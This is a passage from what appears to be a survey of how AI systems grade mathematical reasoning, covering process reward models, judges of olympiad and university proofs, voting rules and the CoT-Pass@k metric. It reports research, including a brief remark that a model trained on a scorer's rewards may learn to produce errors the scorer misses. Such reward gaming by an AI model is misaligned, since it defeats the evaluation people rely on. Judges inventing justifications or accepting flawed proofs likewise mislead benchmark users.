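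The ProcessBench solutions most relevant to benchmark grading are the 521 that have a correct answer but a flawed step. In the Qwen team's results, pooled across the four problem sets, a 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in about 4% of these solutions, and one trained on PRM800K's labels did so in about 33%. The team's best 72-billion-parameter scorer, trained on examples where sampled completions and a model judge agreed on the error, reached about 66%.

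The team also found a sign that some scorers had learned to grade the answer. Four of them gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in over 40% of the solutions they chose.

Researchers have since found better ways to label steps automatically. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels each step by how far it moves the model toward the correct answer, and reports higher ProcessBench scores than with labels from sampled completions. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that human-style step annotations are particularly important for ProcessBench.

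### The newest scores, and what limits them

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on ProcessBench in October 2026. The table adds results from 2024 and 2025 for comparison.

| Grader | Type | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General model | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | General model | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General model | 79.8 |
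| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | Trained verifier | 83.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General model | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General model | 84.9 |

o1-mini, from 2024, is unlikely to be better at finding errors than Claude Fable 5.1. The tests used different prompts, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues treated any unjustified step as wrong, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects validity. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that some labels may be wrong. ProcessBench probably no longer separates the strongest graders.

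The same difference in rules may explain why two small verifiers ranked in opposite orders on two benchmarks. Both write out their reasoning before labeling the steps, but one was trained on PRM800K and the other on proofs whose steps the proof checker Lean had labeled. The PRM800K verifier scored higher on ProcessBench, 83.0 to 74.9, while the Lean-trained verifier scored higher on Hard2Verify, 72.8 to 63.1. Hard2Verify is a newer test of difficult proofs that measures balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on sound and flawed proofs). Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0 on it.

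To build PRMBench, a language model inserted errors of specified types into correct solutions, and people then checked the errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured how often graders found the first error in its 6,216 solutions. Claude Fable 5.1 found it in 48.6% of them, and an untrained Qwen3-8B in 47.6%. The small difference between such unequal models suggests that something other than ability limits the score. One possible reason is that some of the inserted errors are redundant steps, which a grader looking for mistakes can reasonably accept.

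A grader can also name the right step for the wrong reason. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a ProcessBench problem about handshakes on which a model correctly flagged the second step but then changed the answer to 22 instead of 12. MR-GSM8K, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2023, guards against this by requiring a grader to judge whether a grade-school math solution is correct, locate the first error, and explain it. DeepSeek-V2 and Claude 3 Sonnet nearly matched GPT-4 at solving GSM8K problems but scored more than 20 points below it on MR-GSM8K.

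### Beyond mathematics

Most process reward models have been trained only on mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Fifteen language models wrote the solutions, and three people with bachelor's degrees looked for the first error in each. The scoring is the same as on ProcessBench.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.4 on LSR-Ben, and the larger version of ReasonEval scored 51.9 and 16.6, respectively. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model, scored 83.4 on ProcessBench and 63.8 on LSR-Ben. Letting it think before answering raised its LSR-Ben score only to 64.4.

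The team then examined the flawed solutions, using the four best graders of each type.

| Result on flawed solutions | Process reward models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Located the first error | 24.6% | 44.8% |
| Missed it | 52.7% | 26.6% |
| Flagged an earlier, sound step | 22.7% | 28.6% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that process reward models tend to overlook errors, while general models tend to report too many. The first finding is clear, since all four process reward models missed more errors than any of the four general models. The second depends heavily on GPT-5.5, which flagged a sound step before the actual error in 41.7% of cases. The other three general models averaged 24.2%, close to the rate for process reward models. All of these solutions contained an error, so the table does not show how often the graders reject sound solutions.

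### What they cost and where they are used

A process reward model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 trillion operations to score a 1,000-token solution, which takes well under a second on a data-center chip. Verifiers that write out their reasoning need more computation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained verifiers that can write up to 6,656 tokens per proof. The verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. With an F1 of 82.1, this verifier outperformed GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

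Most of the money and computation goes into producing the labels. Sun and colleagues paid annotators $2 each time they read a solution, which took about ten minutes, so three readings cost $6. In *Beyond the First Error*, labeling nearly a million steps with eight completions each took about 23,040 hours on A100 chips, or roughly 83 seconds per step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation with a binary search. The completer starts from the middle of the solution, and the search moves to the second half if any completion succeeds and to the first half if none does. A 16-step solution then needs four rounds of sampling instead of 16.

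A scorer that misjudges many steps can still help developers choose among solutions or actions. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), scoring nine candidate actions at each step, instead of taking a single proposed action, raised an agent's success rate on TauBench, a test of customer-service tasks, from 48.7% to 55.7%. Step scores also provide frequent feedback during training, and developers can check whether the trained model gets more answers right. Wang and colleagues used step scores to train Mistral-7B and raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%. Training with a scorer of whole solutions raised it to 81.8%.

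A published benchmark score must be accurate in absolute terms and fair to models that write differently. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran their PRM800K-trained verifier on proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it accepted about 79% of the proofs, although human graders had marked only about 30% of the full set as fully correct. The pass/fail cutoff may also need adjusting for each subject. Sun and colleagues set it for several scorers using 40 human-labeled solutions from each field, so a benchmark in a new field would need expert labels before it could use those scorers.

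Scorers also become outdated as the models they grade improve. Before further training, Mistral-7B scored higher on MATH when the process reward model chose among its solutions (37.3%) than when a majority vote did (35.1%). After Mistral-7B was trained on rewards from that scorer, the majority vote did better (42.3% to 41.1%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the scorer was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model. Using the same scorer for training and final evaluation would be worse, since the model may have learned to produce errors that the scorer misses. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls it a circular test when the same model judge is used for both.

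## Language models as graders of full solutions

Developers have to train a process reward model on labeled steps, but a general language model can grade a written solution with only a prompt. This model judge reads the whole solution and gives it one grade.

### What a judge receives and returns

Take the earlier solver who looks for every positive integer n with 2^n = n², tries 1 to 10 and answers 2 and 4 without ruling out larger values. The judge's prompt contains the problem and this solution. It may also contain one or both of the following:

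- A reference solution. Here it would check n = 1 to 4, note that 32 > 25 at n = 5, and then argue by induction. If 2^n > n² for some n ≥ 5, then 2^(n+1) > 2n² > (n+1)², so the two sides are never equal again.
- A marking scheme. It might give one point for finding 2 and 4, one for ruling out 1 and 3, and five for proving that no n above 4 works.

The judge returns a pass or fail, a grade on a scale such as the International Mathematical Olympiad's (IMO) 0 to 7, or a list of ticked items whose points a program adds up. The solver above should fail under pass/fail grading, or get 2 out of 7 on the IMO scale.

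Without a reference solution, the judge has to work out whether 2 and 4 are the only answers and what a proof would require, which is most of the work of solving the problem. With a reference, it can check the solution against the reference proof and find that the main part of the argument, which concerns n above 4, is missing. However, the judge may mark down a valid proof for taking a different route from the reference.

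A judge can give different verdicts on the same solution, so researchers often run it several times, or run several models, and combine the verdicts. A majority vote accepts a solution if more than half of the verdicts are passes, and a unanimous rule accepts it only if all of them are. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of sound solutions and 20% of flawed ones, and err independently. A majority vote would accept 97% of the sound solutions and 10% of the flawed ones, while a unanimous rule would accept 73% and 0.8%.

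### Cheap judges with a reference solution

The most detailed study of cost is *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026). It uses IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written proofs for 30 olympiad-style problems, with each proof graded from 0 to 7 by an expert. The judge models received the problem, a reference solution and the proof, but not the marking scheme. They could give a grade of 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a grade of 6 or more counted as a pass. The table shows how often each judge's pass or fail matched the expert's on a random sample of 200 proofs.

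| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.875 | 0.716 | $0.0016 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.860 | 0.664 | $0.0035 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.855 | 0.680 | $0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 0.840 | 0.655 | $0.035 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.795 | 0.568 | $0.0036 |
| Failing every proof | 0.715 | 0 | $0 |

Most of the proofs were flawed, so a grader that failed every proof without reading it would reach 71.5% agreement. Claude Opus 4.7 does only 14 percentage points better.

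At these prices, grading 10,000 proofs costs $16 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, and $1,620 with Claude Opus 4.7. The 0.875 overstates the cheaper model's typical score, because it was the best of four runs that averaged 0.851. Grayzel ran the expensive judges only once. The data support the claim that the two best cheap judges are at most five points worse than the expensive ones, but they do not show that any of them is better.

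### What the voting rule changes

Grayzel then had the three cheap judges grade all 1,000 proofs. The first column of figures below gives the score a benchmark would report, which follows from the published precision and recall.

| Grader | Proofs accepted | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 34.1% | – | – | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 0.640 | 0.953 | 0.801 |
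| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3% | 0.716 | 0.889 | 0.842 |
| Majority of the three | 41.8% | 0.744 | 0.912 | 0.863 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.0% | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.873 |
| All three must pass | 31.0% | 0.855 | 0.777 | 0.879 |

The majority and unanimous rules use the same verdicts and agree with the experts about equally often, but their scores differ by almost 11 points. The unanimous rule suits cases where accepting a bad proof is worse than rejecting a good one, and the majority rule suits the opposite case.

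Even under the unanimous rule, experts had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs (45 of 310). If the three judges made independent mistakes, they would all have accepted only about 3 of the 659 proofs that the experts failed. They accepted 45, so they tend to wrongly accept the same proofs, and adding more judges of the same kind would probably help less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

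Many of the 45 were near misses, as experts had given 32 of them a 4 or a 5. The judges could not return those grades, and a judge that rounds such a proof up to 6 passes it. GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of the 45 without seeing the earlier grades and agreed with the judges on 10. People also find this kind of proof hard to grade. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of graph theory problems, the human experts and the model judge disagreed systematically about long-winded or nearly complete proofs. Kappa between pairs of humans ranged from 0.48 to 0.83.

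The ranking of judges changed when Grayzel repeated the experiment on ProofBench, Ma and colleagues' set of 435 expert-graded proofs. Gemma-4-31B went from the worst of the three to the best (kappa rose from 0.604 to 0.730), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from best to worst (0.717 to 0.609). The trade-off between the two voting rules remained. Grayzel had also predicted that the unanimous rule would have the highest agreement on 600 proofs set aside for a final check, but it tied with the other combinations.

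### Judging without a reference solution

Someone who asks a model to check a new proof usually has no reference solution to give it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without reference solutions on three sets of olympiad-level proofs. On two of the sets, only a proof with the full 7 points counted as correct. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

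The smaller models were also less consistent, giving the same verdict three times in a row up to 25% less often than the leading models. Their main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 points more often on average. They rejected sound proofs about as often as the leading models, with an average difference of 1.1 points.

Naik and colleagues examined how GPT-OSS-120B came to accept flawed proofs. In one case it repeated an invalid step with inequalities and endorsed it. In another it invented a justification missing from the proof, then accepted the proof as if the solver had supplied that justification. *LogicGraph* (2026) reports the same problem in a logic puzzle. A solution concluded from two facts that something was "controlled", without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it. The puzzle stated the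 rule, so a human reader might well have let the omission pass. The gap in the olympiad proof is more serious because the missing justification was a core part of the proof.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. A prompt demanding strict step-by-step checking led the judges to reject many sound proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues then had an AI agent search for better prompts. Across the 12 prompts the agent found, GPT-OSS-120B identified the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, but with the strictest prompt alone it did so in only 108. One prompt makes use of the judge's habit of filling gaps by asking it to repair the proof and to reject the proof if it needed repair.

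Prompts that are good at finding errors also reject sound proofs, in some cases over a third of them. The final method therefore makes 12 calls with 8 different prompts and accepts a proof if at least 8 of the calls pass it. On ProofBench, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. It also raised the share of proofs on which the model gave the same verdict three times from 76.8% to 92.0%.

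A strong judge can come close to human agreement without a reference. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time with one attempt and 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts. Two human graders agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had read. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, which is lower than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof.

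### How much a reference solution helps

Small models trailed the leading ones by about ten points in the study without references, but the best cheap judges in Grayzel's study did not. Grayzel suggests that the reference solution reduced the work the judge had to do. That is plausible, but the studies also used different prompts and pass marks, and Grayzel ran each model at its highest available reasoning effort. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at the highest.

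Giving judges the correct solution helped little in a direct test by Dekoninck and colleagues. Across eight judges, accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and none of the gains was statistically significant. One of the weakest judges gained the most, and GPT-5 lost 0.3 points. One explanation is that the correct solution adds little when a judge can already solve the competition problem. If so, reference solutions might help more on harder problems, which this test did not cover.

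ProofGrader, the judge that Ma and colleagues introduced with ProofBench, receives a reference solution and a marking scheme. According to Grayzel, it reaches expert-level agreement when a strong reasoning model does the grading. A newer test with partial credit gave less encouraging results.

### Trojan-Bench and partial credit

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built Trojan-Bench by taking correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserting errors, such as a logical gap or a misapplied theorem, that should lose particular points under the marking scheme. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The study covers 20 models.

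It measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. Giving a 5 to a solution that deserves 7 counts 4/49 as much as giving it a 0. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. In the full setting, where judges had the reference solution and the marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70. In the blind setting, where judges had neither, the best model scored 0.53. The table gives averages over single attempts for five of the models.

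| Judge | Full setting | Blind setting |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The extra material helped the stronger judges and hurt the weaker ones. Qwen3.5-27B gave 1.9 points too many on average with it, while its average error without it was close to zero. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a marking scheme leads small models to award most of the points on each line. They also made the solutions by inserting a few errors into correct ones, which may contribute because the results still closely resemble the reference. The full setting adds the reference and the marking scheme together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

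Ospanov and colleagues also propose a new way to choose a grade. The model first writes a defense of each grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair a defended grade is on a scale of 1 to 5, and the program decides which grade to examine next with a rule from the theory of multi-armed bandits, the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payoffs. At round t, it picks the grade g with the highest value of

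average rating of g + c × √(2 ln t / number of times g was examined)

The first term favors grades that have done well so far, and the second favors grades that the judge has rarely examined. The main experiment used 16 rounds, and the judge examined each grade once in the first eight. The table compares this bandit grader with a majority vote over 16 attempts using ProofGrader's prompt.

| Judge | Majority vote | Bandit grader |
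|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The headline gain of 26.4% is the average of the four relative improvements, and the strongest judge did not improve. The method mostly makes overly generous judges stricter. Kimi K2.5 went from giving 2.2 points too many to giving 0.2 too many. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it cannot help with new proofs. The sample of 48 solutions to six problems is too small for minor differences between judges to mean much.

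### Item lists in medicine

Medical benchmarks divide the grade into smaller decisions. In HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, physicians wrote a list of criteria for each of 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points. A model judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program divides the total by the highest possible score. For a user who reports crushing chest pain, a list might give 10 points for advice to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and −8 for suggesting that the user wait until morning.

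Deciding whether a response tells the user to call an ambulance is much easier than deciding whether a proof is valid, and a reader can see exactly where the points came from. But the score covers only what the physicians thought to list, so a response loses no points for a dangerous suggestion that no criterion mentions. Item lists work better for advice, where the parts are fairly independent, than for proofs, where one bad step can invalidate the rest.

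### University proofs and false statements

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as graders of university mathematics proofs. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems in ten fields, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Seven models then graded the same proofs using a marking scheme for each problem, and the table shows three of these graders. The figures for sound proofs rejected by GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick follow from the other columns.

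| Grader | Proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3 comes closest to the experts' pass rate, partly because some of its errors offset each other. It accepts two in five flawed proofs but also rejects one in eight sound ones.

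Some problems asked for a proof of a false statement. For one in abstract algebra, solvers "proved" the statement with invented facts. One solver claimed that every ideal in the ring of polynomials in x and y has a single generator, which is false for the ideal generated by x and y. Experts gave such proofs 0, but nearly all the judges gave 0.9. In another problem, one direction of an "if and only if" statement was false. A solver pointed this out and gave a valid counterexample, but DeepSeek-V3 lowered the solver's score to 0.75 for not proving what the problem asked.

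A marking scheme may make this worse, since a scheme for a false statement presumably awards points for steps toward proving it. Gonzalez and colleagues describe individual cases but do not report how often they occur. The experts were not always consistent either. On a different faulty problem, one gave GPT-5 Pro a 0 and commented that its solution called the claim false.

GPT-5.2 Pro also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to several responses that contained only the problem and an error message. These scores are too low to count as passes, but they would raise a benchmark's average score.

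Stricter marking schemes did not solve the problem. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second set of schemes that penalized the use of advanced theorems without proof. Its average scores fell only slightly, so it apparently gave the new penalties little weight. Its correlation with the experts went from 0.69 to 0.67, but the experts had graded by the first set, so this comparison could not have shown much improvement.

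### Do judges favor their own models?

If a judge grades solutions from its own model family more generously, it will distort a ranking that includes that family. The evidence from proofs suggests the effect is small. After adjusting for the experts' grades and each judge's general strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues estimated a same-family advantage of between −0.014 and +0.033 on the 0 to 1 scale. On ProofBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was stricter than the experts with every model, but least strict with its relative DeepSeek-R1. Its pass rate was 2.8 points lower than the experts' for R1's proofs and 6.9 points lower for o3's. Grayzel notes that the sample is too small to tell whether this difference is due to chance.

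There is better evidence that models overlook their own mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues tested four judges on their own proofs, and three were less accurate on these than on other models' proofs. o3 was 76.9% accurate on its own proofs and 83.1% accurate on the whole test set. Presumably, the same weakness that leads a model to write a bad argument also leads it to accept that argument when grading. Using a judge from another model family is a simple precaution, although Grayzel's 45 shared mistakes show that different families also have blind spots in common.

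### Why high agreement can still misrank models

Suppose a share a of a model's solutions are sound, and the judge accepts a share r of sound solutions and a share f of flawed ones. The model's score is then

score = a × r + (1 − a) × f

If r and f are the same for every model being graded, a lenient judge preserves the ranking but shrinks the differences between scores. Two models that are truly 10 points apart will appear 10 × (r − f) points apart. With the QEDBench figures, that is about 5 points when GPT-5.2 Pro is the judge and 2 when Llama 4 Maverick is, so a benchmark needs more problems to tell the models apart.

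The ranking can change when the judge makes different mistakes on different models. In this invented example, the judge agrees with an expert on 90 of each model's 100 solutions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions | 60 | 55 |
| Sound solutions rejected | 8 | 2 |
| Flawed solutions accepted | 2 | 8 |
| Score from the judge | 54 | 61 |

Model A is 5 points better than model B, but the judge scores it 7 points lower. This could happen if A writes terse proofs with unusual approaches and B writes polished ones with hidden gaps. In general, a judge that disagrees with experts on 10% of solutions can move each model's score by up to 10 points in either direction, so it could reverse a true difference of almost 20 points.

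In practice, language model judges make uneven mistakes. In QEDBench, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high on average, while DeepSeek-V3 scored complex analysis proofs 0.14 too low. Lenient grading in combinatorics helps the solvers that are bad at it, because they produce more flawed proofs that a judge could wrongly accept. Experts passed 72.7% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's combinatorics proofs but only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Two judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, also tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, which would favor models that use a lot of it.

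Experts can check for this by grading a sample of solutions from each model and estimating r and f separately. If the estimates differ between models, the formula gives a corrected share of sound solutions for each:

a = (score − f) / (r − f)

A single agreement figure for the whole benchmark, however high, cannot provide this correction. The estimates also become outdated when a new model writes differently from the models in the sample.

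## Whether model graders check the steps or follow the answer

A judge can agree with human graders without reading the reasoning. Suppose that of 100 responses, 60 have a correct answer and sound reasoning, 6 have a correct answer but flawed reasoning, and 34 have a wrong answer. A judge that solves each problem correctly and passes every response with a matching answer will accept 66 responses. It will agree with an expert on 94 of the 100, for a kappa of 0.87, but miss all six responses with flawed reasoning, which step-level grading is meant to catch. Agreement with a second judge doesn't show that either one checks the steps, because two judges that both follow the answer will also agree with each other.

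Most proofs have no short answer for a judge to follow, so the problem of judges following the answer mainly affects benchmarks where they read solutions to final-answer questions. To test whether such a judge checks the steps, researchers introduce errors into the reasoning or the answer of a correct solution, so they know in advance what the verdict should be.

### CoT-Pass@k

The best-known metric that depends on a judge of this kind is CoT-Pass@k, where CoT stands for chain of thought. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Suppose a model samples n responses to a problem, of which c have the correct answer and d have both the correct answer and reasoning that the judge approves. Then

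Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Each fraction is the chance that k responses drawn from the n include no success. If 4 of 8 responses have the correct answer but the judge approves only one of those 4, Pass@2 is 1 − 6/28, or 79%, and CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 21/28, or 25%.

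Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers makes models better on a single attempt, but the base models (the same models before this training) often catch up on Pass@k when k is large. Some researchers concluded that the training adds no new reasoning ability. Wen and colleagues suspected instead that many of the base models' extra correct answers came from bad reasoning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version on Pass@k but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@k, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks.

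The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It graded each solution three times, and the team checked some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand. One of these problems is to find the probability that a randomly colored octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The base model counted 20 suitable colorings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four. The right numbers are 28, 56 and 22, so the three mistakes cancel and the answer is correct. The judge correctly marked the exclusion of colorings with adjacent blue corners as unjustified.

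This example shows that the judge can catch a serious flaw behind a correct answer, but not how often it does.

### Planting errors in correct solutions

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (September 2026) tested the judging step of CoT-Pass@k in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* They used the metric's own prompt, adding two lines for non-English problems, and took the majority of three verdicts. The 720 correct solutions came from two small Qwen3.5 models, and the problems came from AIME 2026 (in English, Portuguese and Turkish), a Turkish olympiad and Portuguese school exams.

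A program made four altered copies of each solution. The table illustrates the alterations with invented solutions to a problem about a shop that sells 12 pens in the morning and 8 in the afternoon at $3 each. The last three columns give the share of solutions each judge accepted. R1-distill is the judge Wen and colleagues used.

| Version | Illustration | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
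|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 12 + 8 = 20, 20 × 3 = 60. Answer: 60 | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number in the middle | 12 + 8 = 21, 20 × 3 = 60. Answer: 60 | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 12 + 8 = 20. Answer: 60 | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer only | 12 + 8 = 20, 20 × 3 = 60. Answer: 61 | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer throughout | 12 + 8 = 20, 20 × 3 = 61. Answer: 61 | 25% | 54% | 62% |

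A wrong number in the middle of the reasoning did not measurably change any judge's acceptance rate, although the judges were prompted to look for errors "even if the final answer is correct". Deleting the end of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points, even though the deletion left a visible break in the text.

Changing only the final answer lowered acceptance by 75 points for V4-Flash and 64 for Qwen3.6. These judges can therefore reject solutions, so they don't accept those with a wrong intermediate number simply because they accept everything. R1-distill comes much closer to accepting everything, since it accepted 71% of solutions with a wrong final answer.

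The solutions in the last row contain more errors than those in the row above, because the wrong value now appears in the reasoning too. A judge that checked the mathematics should not accept more of them, but V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 both did. They evidently gave some credit for reasoning that matched the answer. R1-distill did not show this pattern.

In the results of Taşaltı and colleagues, the verdicts of the two larger judges seem to depend more on whether the answer is correct than on whether the reasoning agrees with it, although the paper concludes that agreement dominates. Making the reasoning agree with the wrong answer recovered only 7 of the 75 points that V4-Flash had lost, and 20 of the 64 that Qwen3.6 had lost. The judges may have solved the problems themselves or noticed the step where the wrong value first appears.

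Requiring all three verdicts to be favorable did not help the graders catch the wrong number in the middle of a solution. Under this rule, V4-Flash accepted 89% of unaltered solutions and 90% of those with the wrong number. R1-distill accepted only 36% of unaltered solutions, partly because many of its judgments ended without a usable verdict.

A lenient reader could call the wrong number in the middle a slip. In the pen example, the next line uses the correct 20, so nothing depends on the mistake. The team did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered numbers. The solutions were long, with a median of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on four of the five problem sets, so a single wrong digit is easy to miss or forgive. But the judges also missed wrong numbers in the Portuguese exam solutions, which had a median of 3,700 tokens. Leniency about slips also does not explain why two judges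 preferred solutions that gave the wrong answer throughout to solutions where only the last line was wrong.

### What happened to the metric

If a judge approves nearly every solution with a correct answer, d is close to c and CoT-Pass@k is close to Pass@k. Taşaltı and colleagues compared four older Qwen2.5 solvers with six newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 solvers, using Qwen3.6 as the judge. The average difference between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points for the older solvers and 4.1 for the newer ones.

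The judge approved 61.6% of the older solvers' correct answers and 94.8% of the newer solvers'. A judge that looked only at answers would have approved all of them, so Qwen3.6 must have found something wrong with over a third of those from the older solvers. It may well catch gross flaws, like the miscounted octagon, but miss one wrong number in a long solution. The newer solvers may also reason better, in which case a good judge would also have produced part of the fall from 19.7 to 4.1. The comparison is observational and cannot separate these explanations.

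The metric also hides rejections. With 64 responses and k = 64, a problem counts as solved if the judge approves one response with a correct answer. The newer solvers often reached the correct answer in dozens of responses, so the judge could reject most of them without changing the score. Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to approve a flawed solution, just as they give a model more chances to guess correctly. If a judge wrongly approves 20% of flawed solutions and its mistakes are independent, a model that reaches the right answer ten times through flawed reasoning has an 89% chance of at least one approval.

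Some of the remaining difference came from judges that ran out of tokens. A judgment that stops before giving a verdict cannot count as an approval, so it can only lower CoT-Pass@k. When the newer solvers thought before answering, the average difference was 5.7 points with Gemma 4 as the judge and 1.4 with Qwen3.6. Gemma 4 hit its token limit on a third to a half of its judgments of the Qwen3.5 solutions. Counting its unfinished judgments as approvals removed 93% of the 5.7 points. That is the most the token limit could explain, because some of those judgments would have ended in rejection. Token limits explain much less of the older solvers' 19.7-point difference. At least 15.2 points remain after the same adjustment.

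The solver's token limit had a much larger effect on the scores. Raising it from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens on the English AIME problems increased Pass@64 from 40.0% to 96.7% for one of the Qwen3.5 models. CoT-Pass@64 rose by the same amount, and the judge did not change the score at either limit.

The newer solvers had at most about 9 billion parameters, and none of the judges was a leading company's flagship model. These limits matter because stronger solvers make different mistakes and stronger judges might notice more.

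### Flagship judges and larger flaws

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested stronger judges on more obvious flaws. They built 1,001 solutions to school and competition problems that reach the original answer through invalid reasoning. Some had their steps shuffled, some lacked an essential step, and some used circular arguments. Others relied on a necessary fact that the team had deleted from the question.

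The judges graded each solution from 0 to 3, using a marking scheme with six worked examples. One example showed that steps in an illogical order should earn only 1 point. The table shows how often five of the nine judges still gave full marks.

| Judge | Flawed solutions given full marks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 | 48.4% |
| o1 | 74.8% |

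The same judges did well when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. Each gave full marks to at least 90.5% of sound solutions and found fault with at least 97.4% of solutions with a wrong answer. Each could also solve the problems with at least 94.7% accuracy.

Missing steps were the hardest flaw for both people and models to catch. In one example, a cyclist makes a 60-mile trip, stops after 20 miles, and stops again 15 miles before the end. The solution notes that 40 miles remain after the first stop and concludes that the stops are 25 miles apart, without writing 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek R1 gave it full marks on the grounds that the solver must have done the subtraction mentally, and many teachers would probably agree.

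Whether GPT-6 Astra was wrong to accept one circular solution is also debatable. In the problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that he must have 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra credited it with an equation it doesn't contain. But the solution does state that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, which amounts to checking the answer. So some of the judges' errors in this study are disagreements about how much a solver has to write down.

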